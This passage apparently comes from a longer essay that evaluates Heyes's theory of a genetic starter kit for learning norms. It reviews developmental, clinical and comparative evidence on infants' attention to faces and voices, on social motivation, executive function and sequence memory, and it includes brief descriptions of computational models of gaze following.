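Babies may be born liking smiles, or they may learn to like them because smiles so often come with milk, warmth and relief (conditioned reinforcement). Heyes's theory can accommodate either possibility, but each raises a difficulty. If babies learn to like smiles, then hunger, a need for comfort and ordinary associative learning may be enough to explain why. Other mammals have all of these, so it is less clear what the genetic change in social motivation contributed. If babies are born liking smiles, the brain must contain something that recognises a smile, or at least some simple feature of one, which is more specific than a general increase in the value of social rewards.

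A preference that appears shortly after birth is not necessarily innate. *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* describes an experiment by Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer, in which newborns changed how they sucked in order to hear their own mother reading a nursery rhyme. They had spent no more than 12 hours with her since birth. No baby could inherit a preference for a particular woman's voice, so they must have learned it in the womb.

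Smiles should be easier to study because a fetus cannot see its mother's face. *A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses Elicits a Profound Cardiac Reaction* describes a suitable method, in which newborns choose between two sounds by pausing for a short or long time before sucking again. An experimenter could replace the sounds with a smiling face and another face that moved as much and had equally strong contrasts. If babies only a few hours old adjusted their pauses to see the smile, it would be hard to attribute the preference to feeding.

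If newborns showed no liking for smiles, it could still be inborn, because many traits mature after birth and newborns see poorly. Researchers could then ask parents to make an arbitrary gesture, such as touching an ear, whenever they fed or comforted the baby over some weeks. If the gesture became as rewarding as a smile, learning would be enough to explain the liking for smiles. If smiles were still more rewarding, even when they had accompanied comfort no more often than the gesture had, that would point to something inborn.

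Experiments with older babies show that the timing of smiles matters. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* recounts how researchers let infants of 6 to 12 weeks interact with their mothers over a video link, then replayed an earlier recording of the mother, so that she behaved as before but no longer in response to the baby. The infants became confused and upset, and happily engaged again when the live link returned. By that age, though, they could have learned to expect replies, so the experiment cannot show where either liking came from.

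### Whether norm-following rises and falls with social motivation

If social motivation drives norm learning, people with more of it should follow norms better, other things being equal. Williams syndrome, autism and psychopathy allow only rough tests of this prediction, because each condition also affects other abilities.

Williams syndrome affects roughly one person in 7,500. Most people with it have an intellectual disability, and they are typically affectionate and eager to engage even with strangers. Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023), in *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, tested whether a smile helps them learn. Participants chose repeatedly between two balloons, one of which won two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A win brought an animation of a smiling woman in one round of 75 choices and a pile of gold coins in another. The smile improved learning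 in the 25 people with Williams syndrome, but not in the 24 people with other intellectual disabilities or the 56 typical controls.

This is good evidence that approval can be unusually rewarding in Williams syndrome and that the extra reward affects learning. But the samples were small, and most people did the task at home, some with a helper beside them. Typical people, who according to Heyes have a heightened appetite for social reward, learned no better from a smile than from a cartoon of coins.

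Learning which balloon wins is still far from learning a norm. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 people with Williams syndrome, with an average age of 22 and an average mental age of about six, and 20 typical children of similar mental age. Each participant received six sweets and could give some to an absent person. At first, the two groups gave similar amounts. After watching an adult give, the Williams group gave more than before, often more than half, while the typical children gave less.

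In a second game, played by groups of 14 and 17 participants, one person could accept a division of treats or reject it so that neither player got anything. Both groups rejected divisions that favoured the other player and accepted those that favoured themselves. Foti and colleagues concluded that social motivation is enough for generous sharing and for the self-interested side of fairness. It was apparently not enough to make participants refuse an unfair advantage, which children in several countries start to do at about nine. The participants with Williams syndrome were on average well over a decade older than that and had always been strongly interested in people, but they still accepted unfair advantages. Their limited reasoning is a likely cause.

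In everyday life, too, friendliness towards strangers often breaks norms about whom to approach and how. *Adaptive behavior in Chinese children with Williams syndrome* notes that many parents find it hard to teach these children to behave in socially acceptable ways, even though they are good at starting interactions. If wanting approval were the main requirement for learning norms, these children should be among the easiest to teach. Heyes can fairly reply that norm learning also needs the rest of her kit, including working memory and self-control, but this means that social motivation cannot compensate for weakness in the other items.

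Researchers also disagree about what makes people with Williams syndrome so sociable. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* lists three explanations: a stronger drive for social contact, stronger emotional responses, and a lack of social fear. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes another, that they have the usual wish to approach people but cannot inhibit it. If fearlessness or weak inhibition is responsible, the syndrome is better evidence about the effects of extra tolerance than about the effects of a greater liking for approval. Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2019) take a related view in *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, describing people with the syndrome as hyper-domesticated.

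Researchers dispute whether autistic people have low social motivation. In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues argued that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life, and that many of their social difficulties follow from this. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar replied in 2019 that psychologists had misread behaviour such as avoiding eye contact as a lack of social interest. Autistic people can avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, for example, and many report that they want friends.

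Whichever side is right, autistic people can know norms well. *Integrating intention and context* found no difference between a small group of adults with Asperger syndrome (now diagnosed as autism) and controls in their knowledge of social norms or in how they judged accidental and intentional harm. Either these adults had enough social motivation, or people can learn norms without the usual amount of it, perhaps by studying them deliberately. But a questionnaire measures whether people know norms, not whether they follow them, and a small study could easily miss a modest difference.

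In a 2011 experiment by Keise Izuma and colleagues, typical adults gave more to charity when someone was watching, whereas an observer made no reliable difference to how much autistic adults gave. This suggests that the immediate prospect of approval influenced the autistic adults less. It does not make them worse at following norms, since someone who gives the same amount whether or not anyone is looking is closer to following norms when unwatched than someone who gives more for an audience.

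Psychopathy seems to fit Heyes's prediction best, though more clearly for following norms than for knowing them. People with this personality disorder lack remorse, exploit others and often break serious norms. Elizabeth O'Nions and colleagues reported in 2017 that boys with behaviour problems and callous traits, who are at risk of developing psychopathy, felt less desire than other boys to join in when they heard laughter. Here weaker pleasure in company accompanies weaker norm-following. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners in 2012 to pick out which acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, those with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

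The low interest in company may not cause the norm-breaking, however. People with psychopathy also have trouble learning from rewards and punishments in general, as Heyes notes, which could prevent them from acquiring good habits however much they valued smiles. The psychologist James Blair emphasises another deficit, a weak response to other people's fear and sadness. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone they have hurt cry, and this discourages them from doing it again. Heyes thinks children can learn such reactions, for instance by being distressed themselves while others are, so she does not include an aversion to others' distress in the kit. If this aversion is partly inborn, the kit lacks a drive that may matter more than the desire for approval for norms against harm. Many people with psychopathy are charming and enjoy being admired, and people can win approval from those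 they are cheating.

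## Attention to faces and voices: what the child notices

A child can learn from approval only if it notices other people's reactions. Heyes bases the kit's inborn preferences for faces and voices on experiments with newborns. The newborns turned for longer towards a face-like triangle of dark blobs than towards the same triangle upside down, and they sucked harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch and spectrum. Heyes also states that other primates have no such inborn preferences. Without that comparison, these inherited preferences would not count as something that distinguishes humans from other primates.

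### How newborns respond to faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank. The babies had seen almost no faces before the test, and the delivery staff had worn partial masks.

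Many psychologists doubted this result, but two experiments in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) partly confirmed it. In one, an experimenter held each of 24 newborns on her lap and moved head-shaped cards in an arc above the baby, without knowing which card she was holding. On average, the babies' eyes followed a face for 48 degrees, a scrambled face for 40 and a blank for 21. Having some pattern to look at thus made a bigger difference than having the features in the right places.

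The other experiment, the closest to the one Heyes describes, tested 41 newborns with four patterns: a drawn face, three dark squares placed like eyes and a mouth, the same squares upside down, and a face with its features rearranged. The babies' eyes followed the drawn face further than the inverted squares or the rearranged face. But they did not follow the upright squares reliably further than the inverted ones, and their head turns did not differ reliably between patterns. The experiment supports an early preference for a drawn face, but not the preference for a triangle of blobs that Heyes reports.

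She also cites a 2017 experiment in which Vincent Reid and colleagues shone three dots of light through the abdomens of 39 women in late pregnancy and watched the fetuses by ultrasound. The fetuses turned their heads more often towards an upright triangle of dots than towards an inverted one. In 2018 Anne Scheel and colleagues criticised the statistics and objected that the mothers' tissue would have scattered the light until the dots blurred together. If the fetuses could not have seen a triangle, their head turns are not evidence of a preference for face-like patterns.

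Recordings of brain activity give better evidence that newborns distinguish upright from inverted patterns. Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, showed babies one to four days old schematic faces that appeared and disappeared at a steady rhythm. The babies' brain activity followed that rhythm more strongly when the faces were upright than when they were inverted. The researchers traced the activity to areas that overlap with those adults use for faces, and concluded that this specialised route for processing faces already works at birth.

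They used EEG, which locates brain activity only approximately, as *Face detection mechanisms* points out. A baby can also see many faces in four days. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* found stronger brain responses to a moving face in newborns who were some hours older, so even brief experience may matter. Eye movements showed no such increase with age. Among Morton and Johnson's 41 newborns, the preference for the face was if anything slightly weaker in older babies, and it was clearly weaker in a later sample of 20 babies on their second day. Learning may therefore explain part of the brain response without explaining why newborns turn towards faces.

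Newborns see only large, high-contrast shapes, so they might look at faces just because a face contains several. Kleiner tested this explanation in 1987 with 48 babies about two days old. She gave a lattice the same amount of contrast at each scale as a face, using a mathematical technique that separates these amounts from where the contrast lies. Babies who responded only to the amounts would have found the two equally attractive, but they looked at the face 69 percent of the time. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence that babies are born with information about how the parts of a face fit together, although Kleiner did not.

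The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* favours a simpler explanation, that newborns like patterns with more detail in the upper half and features that fit the shape of the outline. Faces have both properties, but so do other things. Morton and Johnson also mention a checkerboard, designed to suit newborn eyesight, that attracted babies far more than the drawn face did.

This dispute makes little difference to the child. Few things near a newborn are top-heavy, high in contrast, close and moving, so even a crude preference would pick out faces most of the time. The dispute matters more to the claim about evolution, because if the preference is a side effect of how immature eyes work, selection may never have favoured genes for directing babies towards faces.

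The preference also fades quickly. Morton and Johnson found that babies of about four weeks still followed a face further than scrambled patterns, but babies of about six weeks did not. Ten-week-olds looked longer at a still face than at other patterns, but five-week-olds did not. They proposed two mechanisms to explain this, CONSPEC and CONLERN. CONSPEC is inborn, probably lies below the cortex, and turns the baby towards faces. CONLERN gradually learns what faces look like and takes over in the second or third month. They assumed that CONLERN is an ordinary learning mechanism that becomes good at faces because the baby has looked at so many of them. Heyes explains fear of snakes in the same way.

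### Speech, monkey calls and the womb

Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker let newborns play sounds by sucking on a dummy, as Floccia and colleagues had done. The sounds were either a nonsense word, such as "lif", or a computer-generated sound with the melody and main frequencies of speech. Vouloumanos told Science Update that as the session went on, newborns sucked more and more to hear the word and less and less to hear the other sound.

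But synthetic tones differ from speech in many ways, so *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech* (Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues, 2010) compared nonsense speech with rhesus monkey calls. Thirty newborns showed no preference between them, though they preferred both to synthetic sounds. Sixteen three-month-olds preferred speech. Vouloumanos had expected the newborns to prefer it too. "I kept testing more babies because I couldn't believe it," she told LiveScience (*Monkey's Voice Good as Human's for Newborn Babies*). No difference appeared, so the extra testing did not produce a false positive. Newborns seem to like a broad class of animal voices, and a particular liking for human speech may develop later.

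In *Infants' preference for speech is stable across the first year of life*, Issard, Tsuji and Cristia combined 38 experiments on 791 infants and found a medium-sized preference for speech. The pattern of results suggested that some studies with negative findings had gone unpublished, but the preference remained after they corrected for this. They found no reliable change with age, or reliable difference between experiments that compared speech with other vocal sounds and those that compared it with non-vocal sounds. They warn that a significant result at one age and a non-significant result at another do not prove that infants changed in between. A preference for speech in the first year is therefore well established, but it is less certain whether that preference narrows from primate voices to human ones.

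Babies might also learn to like speech in the womb, as they learn to like their own mother's voice. According to *Responses to Vocalizations and Auditory Controls in the Human Newborn Brain*, a fetus can process that voice about three months before full term. One test would be to play newborns a language their mothers do not speak, but Issard and her colleagues found that experimenters had tested newborns only with their native language. The monkey calls are some evidence against learning, since no fetus had heard one, but a baby could still have generalised from its mother's voice to other sounds made by a throat and mouth.

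Newborns also respond to tone of voice. In *First Sounds of Emotion*, they sucked more during happy speech than during neutral or sad speech. An inborn liking for happy voices would give babies part of the liking for approval that Heyes's account needs, but they could have learned to like happy voices before birth, too.

### What twins can show

In *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023), Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues studied 536 Swedish twins at five months. Each baby saw sets of five pictures, one of them a face, while a camera tracked its eyes. A baby with no preference would have looked at the face first in about 20 percent of trials and spent about 20 percent of its looking time on it.

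| Measure | Average | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the face first | 30 percent of trials | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Time spent on the face | 44 percent of looking time | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that is due to genetic differences between them:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

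Identical twins share all the genes that vary between people, and fraternal twins share half of them on average. Doubling the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations therefore gives a rough estimate of heritability. For time spent looking at the face, this is 2 × (0.46 − 0.21) = 0.50, close to the full statistical model's estimate of 0.46.

These numbers don't measure whether the preference is inborn. If every baby inherited an equally strong preference, genes would explain why babies look at faces but not why some look more than others, and heritability would be zero. Portugal and her colleagues make a similar point about the low figure for first looks, which is that the genes behind a tendency that matters for survival may vary little. A learned skill can also be heritable. Genes partly explain, for example, why some children read better than others. The study does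 establish that genes affecting attention to faces vary today. If they also varied among human ancestors, natural selection could have acted on that variation.

The study also weakly tests whether looking at faces helps children learn from people. Babies who spent more time looking at the face at five months understood slightly more words at 14 months, but looking time explained less than 2 percent of the differences in vocabulary. After correction for multiple tests, the researchers found no link with social communication at 14 months, with self-regulation at 14 or 24 months, or with the words children spoke at 24 months. Perhaps nearly all babies look at faces enough that more looking adds little. Parents' questionnaires may also be too crude to detect a small benefit.

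Babies with an unusually weak preference might be more informative. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes an experiment in which newborns with a family history of autism lacked the usual preference for face-like patterns. But Portugal and her colleagues found no association between looking at faces and common genetic variants linked to autism. Researchers would also need to know how the newborns later developed before they could connect their early attention with their grasp of norms.

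### Monkeys and chicks that had never seen a face

To find out whether other primates lack an inborn preference for faces, researchers need animals that have never seen one.

Yoichi Sugita reared Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months with caregivers who hid their faces behind masks. In 2008 he reported that the monkeys, before they had seen any real face, preferred photographs of human and monkey faces to photographs of other objects. They could also tell individual faces of both species apart. After a month of seeing the faces of only one species, they were good at recognising that species' faces but had difficulty with the other's.

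Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues got the opposite result in 2017, also with macaques raised without exposure to faces. They scanned the monkeys' brains and tracked their eyes. Ordinary monkeys looked mostly at faces and had patches of cortex that respond to faces. The deprived monkeys looked at hands more than at faces, and had patches for hands and other things but none for faces. Arcaro and his colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate.

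The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, which would support Heyes on monkeys. A human newborn's tendency to follow faces fades within about six weeks. If young macaques have a similar tendency, it could have faded after weeks without faces, and tests months later would have missed it. Sugita's result is harder to reconcile with Heyes's statement, because monkeys without an inborn preference should have had no reason to choose the faces. But Sugita tested still photographs, and a general liking for some visual property of faces could explain his result, as it might in babies.

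Chickens are even harder for her to explain. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, studied newly hatched chicks alongside human newborns because an experimenter can keep a chick from seeing anything like a face until the test. Chicks kept this way prefer to approach face-like patterns, as *Origins of Knowledge* reports. Either the bias is older than the split between birds and mammals, or it evolved more than once.

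Hearing may follow the same pattern. Ramus, Hauser and Miller found that human newborns and cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, could both tell Dutch sentences from Japanese ones, but not when the recordings played backwards. Newborns thus seem to distinguish the languages using hearing abilities that other primates share. The experiment didn't measure preference, so humans could still be unusual in how much they like voices.

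Heyes could fall back on the claim that humans inherit stronger biases than other primates do. This would fit a genetic starter kit made up of differences of degree, but checking it would require giving newborns of several species the same test. The comparison hardly matters to an engineer, because a machine would lack the bias even if all these species shared it.

### Two programs that turn a bias into a skill

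To learn from faces, babies need to do more than look at them. Towards the end of the first year, they also look where other people are looking, which lets them work out what a smile or a sharp word is about. In 2006 Jochen Triesch and colleagues published a computer model of how this skill could develop from simpler parts.

In the model, a simulated infant faces a caregiver, with several locations around them where interesting objects can appear. The infant repeatedly decides whether to keep looking at the same thing and, if not, where to look next. It receives a reward for looking at objects or the caregiver's face, but the reward declines the longer it looks, much as a baby gets bored. When it looks at the caregiver, it also sees which way her head is turned.

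The infant learns by temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. In its usual form the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s. After acting, the learner receives a reward r, enters a new situation s′, and takes action a′. If r plus Q(s′, a′), discounted by γ, exceeds the old estimate, the estimate rises. The learning rate α sets how far it moves, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

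Suppose there are ten locations and one toy, and the caregiver looks at the toy three times out of four. When the infant tires of her face and looks away, it finds the toy 10 percent of the time if it looks at random and 75 percent of the time if it looks where her head points. The estimated value of looking left when her head points left therefore rises, and the same happens for every other direction. Eventually the infant follows her gaze reliably, although nothing in the program represents what she sees or wants.

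Triesch and his colleagues then varied how rewarding the face was. When the infant found it unrewarding or unpleasant, as some theories of autism suggest, it seldom saw which way the caregiver's head was turned and learned to follow her gaze late or not at all. When the face was extremely rewarding, as it may be in Williams syndrome, the infant also learned more slowly, because it kept staring at the caregiver instead of turning to the toy. A designer who copied the kit would therefore need to know how strong the preference should be, which Heyes doesn't specify when she describes it as "enhanced".

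The model depends on a caregiver who tends to look at things the infant will like. If she looked around at random, the direction of her head would not predict where those things are. The programmers also gave the infant the ability to tell which way a head is turned, which is difficult to do from an image.

Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) addressed that difficulty. They gave their program ordinary, unlabeled video of people moving about and handling objects. The program had one unusual built-in component, a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a stationary patch that then moves or changes. A hand picking up a cup is an example.

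The detector marks the place where one thing set another in motion, without recognising hands, and the program saves that part of the image. Hands cause many such events, so many of the saved images contain one, and the program learns what these images have in common. It also learns where hands tend to be in relation to the face and the rest of the body. Each kind of knowledge helps to extend the other. The program uses hands in familiar poses to learn what the surrounding body looks like, and familiar arrangements of the body to find hands in new poses.

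The program also learns about gaze from mover events. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the moment of contact the line from the face to the hand gives the approximate direction of gaze. The program stores the face's appearance with that direction, then estimates the gaze of a new face from the most similar stored faces. The program learned to detect hands in complicated scenes, and its gaze estimates came close to those of adults looking at the same images. Without the mover signal, other unsupervised learning methods failed to pick out hands, which are small, change shape constantly and do not stand out in a video.

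Today's vision systems recognise hands and gaze much better than Ullman's program, but they train on far larger collections of images. The program is still informative because it shows how a fixed circuit can lead a learner to a concept that the circuit does not contain.

Attention to faces and voices is the part of the kit closest to working code, but the code does not match Heyes's list exactly. The most important built-in part of Ullman's program detects one thing moving another. This is more specific than the tendency Heyes notes in newborns, who, like many other animals, attend more to biological than to non-biological motion. The detector is small in that it is easy to write down, but it comes close to a built-in idea of cause. In Nichols's theory, the child has such an idea from the start, whereas Heyes would prefer to explain it as learned.

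"Attention bias" can also describe different designs, and Heyes does not choose between them. Morton and Johnson describe the newborn bias as working like a reflex that turns the eyes. In Triesch's model it is a reward for looking, and in Ullman's program it selects examples to learn from. Researchers who train artificial agents have also added an attention term to the training objective. Unlike a reflex, a reward can make a learner seek out faces that are out of view, but it can also make the learner stare too long.

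Neither program learns a norm. Triesch's simulated infant would follow a caregiver's gaze to a broken vase, but her anger would not work as a punishment unless the infant also had something like a liking for approval.

### Children born blind or deaf

A child born blind may well inherit the usual bias towards faces but can never use it, and the same goes for a child born profoundly deaf and the bias towards voices. If such children become ordinary norm-followers, then neither bias is necessary for learning norms, at least when the child can use the other.

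Blind babies respond to people from early on. In the 1970s the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg observed that they smiled at their parents' voices, though less reliably than sighted babies smile at faces, and that touch and physical play drew smiles more easily. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl, Kelli, who used words for seeing in a surprisingly consistent way. When told she could touch a table but not "look" at it, she tapped it. When then told she could look, she explored it thoroughly with her hands. She had learned to apply a prohibition and a permission about something sighted people do with their eyes.

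Children born with dense cataracts that surgeons treat some months later miss the weeks in which newborns preferentially turn towards faces. Maurer, in *Visual Development*, describes how this early loss of vision changes later visual development even when treatment comes in the first few months. Face processing is among the abilities that suffer. If the newborn preference for faces were necessary for learning norms, these children should also have trouble with norms, but researchers have studied their vision much more closely than their norm-following.

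Deaf children show that hearing voices is not necessary for learning norms. Communities of deaf signers have some norms that hearing people lack. It is usually acceptable to get someone's attention by tapping their shoulder or flicking the lights, and rude to look away while someone is signing to you. Children who grow up in these communities learn such rules by sight and touch.

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom sign poorly at first. In 2007 Brenda Schick and colleagues reported that deaf children with deaf, signing parents understood other people's false beliefs as well as hearing children of the same age, while deaf children with hearing parents were considerably delayed. Both groups were deaf, so the difference cannot come from missing voices and probably comes from access to language. The study tested mindreading rather than norm-following, which psychologists have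 tested far less in deaf children.

It also suggests a good test of Heyes's theory. A deaf child with little access to language can still see smiles and frowns. If Heyes is right that general learning from social rewards is enough for early compliance, and that conversation later produces explicit thinking about norms, such a child should mostly behave in ways the family approves of but be slow to understand why. If the child also had trouble with simple compliance, language would matter earlier than Heyes thinks. If the child understood norms at the usual age, conversation would matter less than he thinks.

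Children born both blind and deaf would show whether a child can learn norms without either bias, but the condition is rare and often comes with other disabilities, so a failure to learn them would be hard to interpret. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind writer, is not a clear case either, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

Families also compensate by guiding some of the attention that a built-in bias would otherwise guide. Parents may put a blind child's hands on the thing they are talking about, or wait until a deaf child is looking before they sign. Designers can similarly control what a machine attends to by choosing its training data, so a built-in bias towards people would matter most in a machine that, like a baby, decides for itself where to look.

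## Larger memory and faster learning: what the child can retain

A child who notices a frown and dislikes it learns little unless she remembers what she was doing when it came. The third item in the kit is associative learning, which lets her connect the frown with what she was doing. Heyes thinks this learning is probably faster, more parallel and more closely tied to context in people than in other apes.

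Suppose a boy is learning where he may shout. If he learns fast, he may need two scoldings in the library instead of twenty. If he learns in parallel, he can pick up the library's rules about running and eating in the same week. If he ties what he learns to its context, he will not start whispering in the playground, but he may also learn that shouting is safe whenever the librarian is out.

Heyes cites two papers for this claim, but neither compares humans with apes. In one, Joël Fagot and Robert Cook trained baboons and pigeons for several years to give the right response to each of a growing set of pictures. The pigeons remembered 800 to 1,200 pictures and the baboons at least 3,500. In the other, Peter Holland reviewed experiments, mostly on rats, in which a signal meant something only in certain circumstances. The papers show that memory capacity differs between species and that other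 animals can learn from context, but not how far humans exceed chimpanzees in either ability.

Heyes adds executive functions, the abilities that let people act on a goal instead of on their first impulse. Inhibition means overriding a strong impulse, as a child does when she leaves the cake alone until the guests arrive. Working memory holds and updates information for a short time, such as whose turn is next. Cognitive flexibility, or shifting, means switching between tasks or between the features that matter. *The shifting shelf task* describes a test of this flexibility in which two shelves hold the same four boxes, and the right box to choose depends on the shelf. Many norms also depend on context in this way. For example, the right way to greet someone can depend on whose house one is in.

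Nobody doubts that people have stronger executive functions than other animals, or that learning and culture contribute a good deal to them. Heyes's main evidence that genes also contribute is that the prefrontal cortex, which is central to these functions, is disproportionately large and well connected in humans. But Robert Barton and Chris Venditti argued in 2013 that human frontal lobes are about as large as one would expect in a brain of our size.

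### How chimpanzees compare with preschool children

*The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (Völter, Reindl and colleagues, 2022) compared 185 children in Scotland, nearly all aged three to five, with 55 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries on nine non-verbal tasks. In the inhibition tasks, participants had to ignore a reward they could see but not reach, and choose an opaque container. In the working-memory tasks, they had to remember where rewards were while searching for others. In most of the shifting tasks, they had to stop attending to a feature that had previously mattered.

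The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. Most scores are the proportion of correct choices. The shelf score is the proportion of possible switches that participants made, and the memory grid score measures how close they came to the right place.

| Function | Task | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Boxes | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Inhibition | Cylinders | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Inhibition | Grid | 0.54 | 0.47 |
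| Shifting | Boxes | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Shifting | Shelf | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Shifting | Tray | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Working memory | Boxes | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Working memory | Grid | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Working memory | Updating | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Children did better on eight of the nine tasks, with by far the largest gap in the first. Both species began that task with a similar pull towards the visible reward (88 percent in children and 85 percent in chimpanzees), but the children were much better at learning to resist it. The gap may therefore reflect faster learning as much as stronger self-control.

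Völter and colleagues warn against comparing the species directly, because the children were still developing and the chimpanzees were adults. The procedures also differed. In the one task where chimpanzees did better, they had up to 72 searches and the children had at most 24.

Apes do better on other tests. The BBC Science Focus article *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"* reports on a study by researchers from St Andrews and the Max Planck Institute. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed numerals scattered across a screen, then covered them with white squares. A young chimpanzee touched the squares in numerical order more accurately than university students did. But he had practised far more, and Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later found that people could match him after enough practice.

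Völter and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether executive functions are one ability or several. In both children and chimpanzees, scores on different tasks were only weakly or moderately related, even when the tasks were meant to measure the same function. A single common factor explained 16 percent of the variation among the children and 19 percent among the chimpanzees, and it was unclear from the data whether there were one, two or three underlying abilities. The samples were small for this kind of analysis, but Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) also say the structure of executive function in preschoolers is still debated. This is a difficulty for a kit that includes "more executive function", because there may be no single quantity for genes to increase.

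### A shorter list: memory for order

Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind, who study animal behaviour and cultural evolution, hypothesize that humans evolved the ability to remember the order of events accurately, and think this change may have been decisive. Stockholm University's *The sense of order distinguishes humans from other animals* (2023) calls this ability necessary for language, planning and sequential thinking.

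*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 1,540 results from 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals made systematic errors, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, and some errors persisted after thousands of trials. The paper explains these errors with a trace memory model, in which each event leaves a trace that soon fades. An animal that has seen red and then green has a weak trace of red and a stronger one of green, which gives it a hint about the order but no record of it.

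Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) studied bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* because no one had tested great apes in a way that could check this explanation. Two of the bonobos first learned to pick the coloured square that matched one they had just seen. Their accuracy fell quickly when the researchers added delays of a few seconds, whereas people can do such tasks without error after 48 hours. This rapid forgetting applies to arbitrary items. Apes can recognise former companions after years apart, and remembering companions is more useful for learning norms than remembering arbitrary items.

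Four bonobos watched a screen show two colours in succession, each for one second. If blue came before yellow, pressing the button on the left earned food. If yellow came before blue, or the same colour appeared twice, pressing the button on the right earned food. (The colours were reversed for half the bonobos.) After more than 2,000 trials each, the bonobos had not learned to distinguish the two orders. Five students learned the task in about 22 trials on average. The minimum was 20, because they had to get 80 percent of their last 20 trials right.

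The contrast may not be entirely due to memory for order. The two mixed sequences end in different colours, so a bonobo could have told them apart by remembering only the last colour. In each block of 18 trials, nine showed the target sequence and three showed each of the others. Someone who pressed left whenever the last colour was yellow would be wrong only on the three double-yellow trials and get 15 out of 18 right, or 83 percent. That would meet the students' criterion without any memory for order. Two of the bonobos had already shown that they could remember a colour that had just vanished, so their failure suggests that they had trouble working out what the task required, whether or not they could remember order.

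Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, raise a similar objection. People meet sequences constantly in speech, games and lessons, so they readily guess that order might matter. Reindl and colleagues designed a task in which the order had a visible purpose. An experimenter dropped a ball of paper towel and a reward into an opaque tube above a box. If the paper towel went in first, it blocked the reward's fall, and the participant could get the reward by pointing to the tube. If the reward went in first, it fell into the box and was lost.

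Seven of 13 chimpanzees passed the training and went on to the test. None passed it within the planned 300 trials, though one succeeded after 324. Too few completed the test to show whether a causal purpose helps chimpanzees, but it did help people. When the experimenters removed the causal connection and gave the reward from a separate box, children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11.

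Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that people still learned much faster than the one successful chimpanzee, and that trace memory could explain the apes' results. They are right that the chimpanzees provide little evidence against the hypothesis. The children's results are a bigger problem, because many four-year-olds struggled with the task even though they must be able to remember order to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If a child with a good memory for order can fail, an ape's failure is weak evidence that it lacks such a memory. Reindl and colleagues acknowledge that their task also demanded a lot of inhibition and working memory.

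The trace model also has a gap. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) points out that the model explains why animals perform poorly, but not why they need hundreds of trials to improve. The paper raises the possibility that humans and animals differ instead in how they tune chunking, the process of grouping items that occur together into a single unit.

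This affects how large the proposed genetic change is. The sequence hypothesis has one item where Heyes has several, and memory for order is domain-general. But a faithful record of order would be a new kind of memory rather than more of an existing kind, so it is not Small Ordinary in Heyes's sense. She sees no evidence that associative learning changed in kind during human evolution. Differently tuned chunking would fit her view better, and she may need something like it because her accounts of language and imitation rely on general sequence learning.

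### Why order is useful and expensive

Suppose a child can do six things with a box, and it opens only after four of them in the right order. Actions can repeat, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible sequences. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, give a general formula for how long random exploration should take:

expected attempts = mˡ ÷ r

Here m is the number of actions available, l is the length of the sequence, and r is the number of sequences that earn a reward. With one successful sequence, the child would need 1,296 attempts on average. With ten actions and a sequence of ten, the average would be 10 billion. Lind and Jon-And cite observations of wild chimpanzees, which took nearly four years to combine the five basic actions of cracking a nut with a stone.

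An animal can do much better if each correct step brings something it has learned to like, such as a click. It then needs at most six tries at each of the four steps, or 24 in all, and no memory of the whole sequence. Trainers use this kind of conditioned reinforcement to teach animals long routines. A child who watches someone open the box and remembers the order may need only one attempt.

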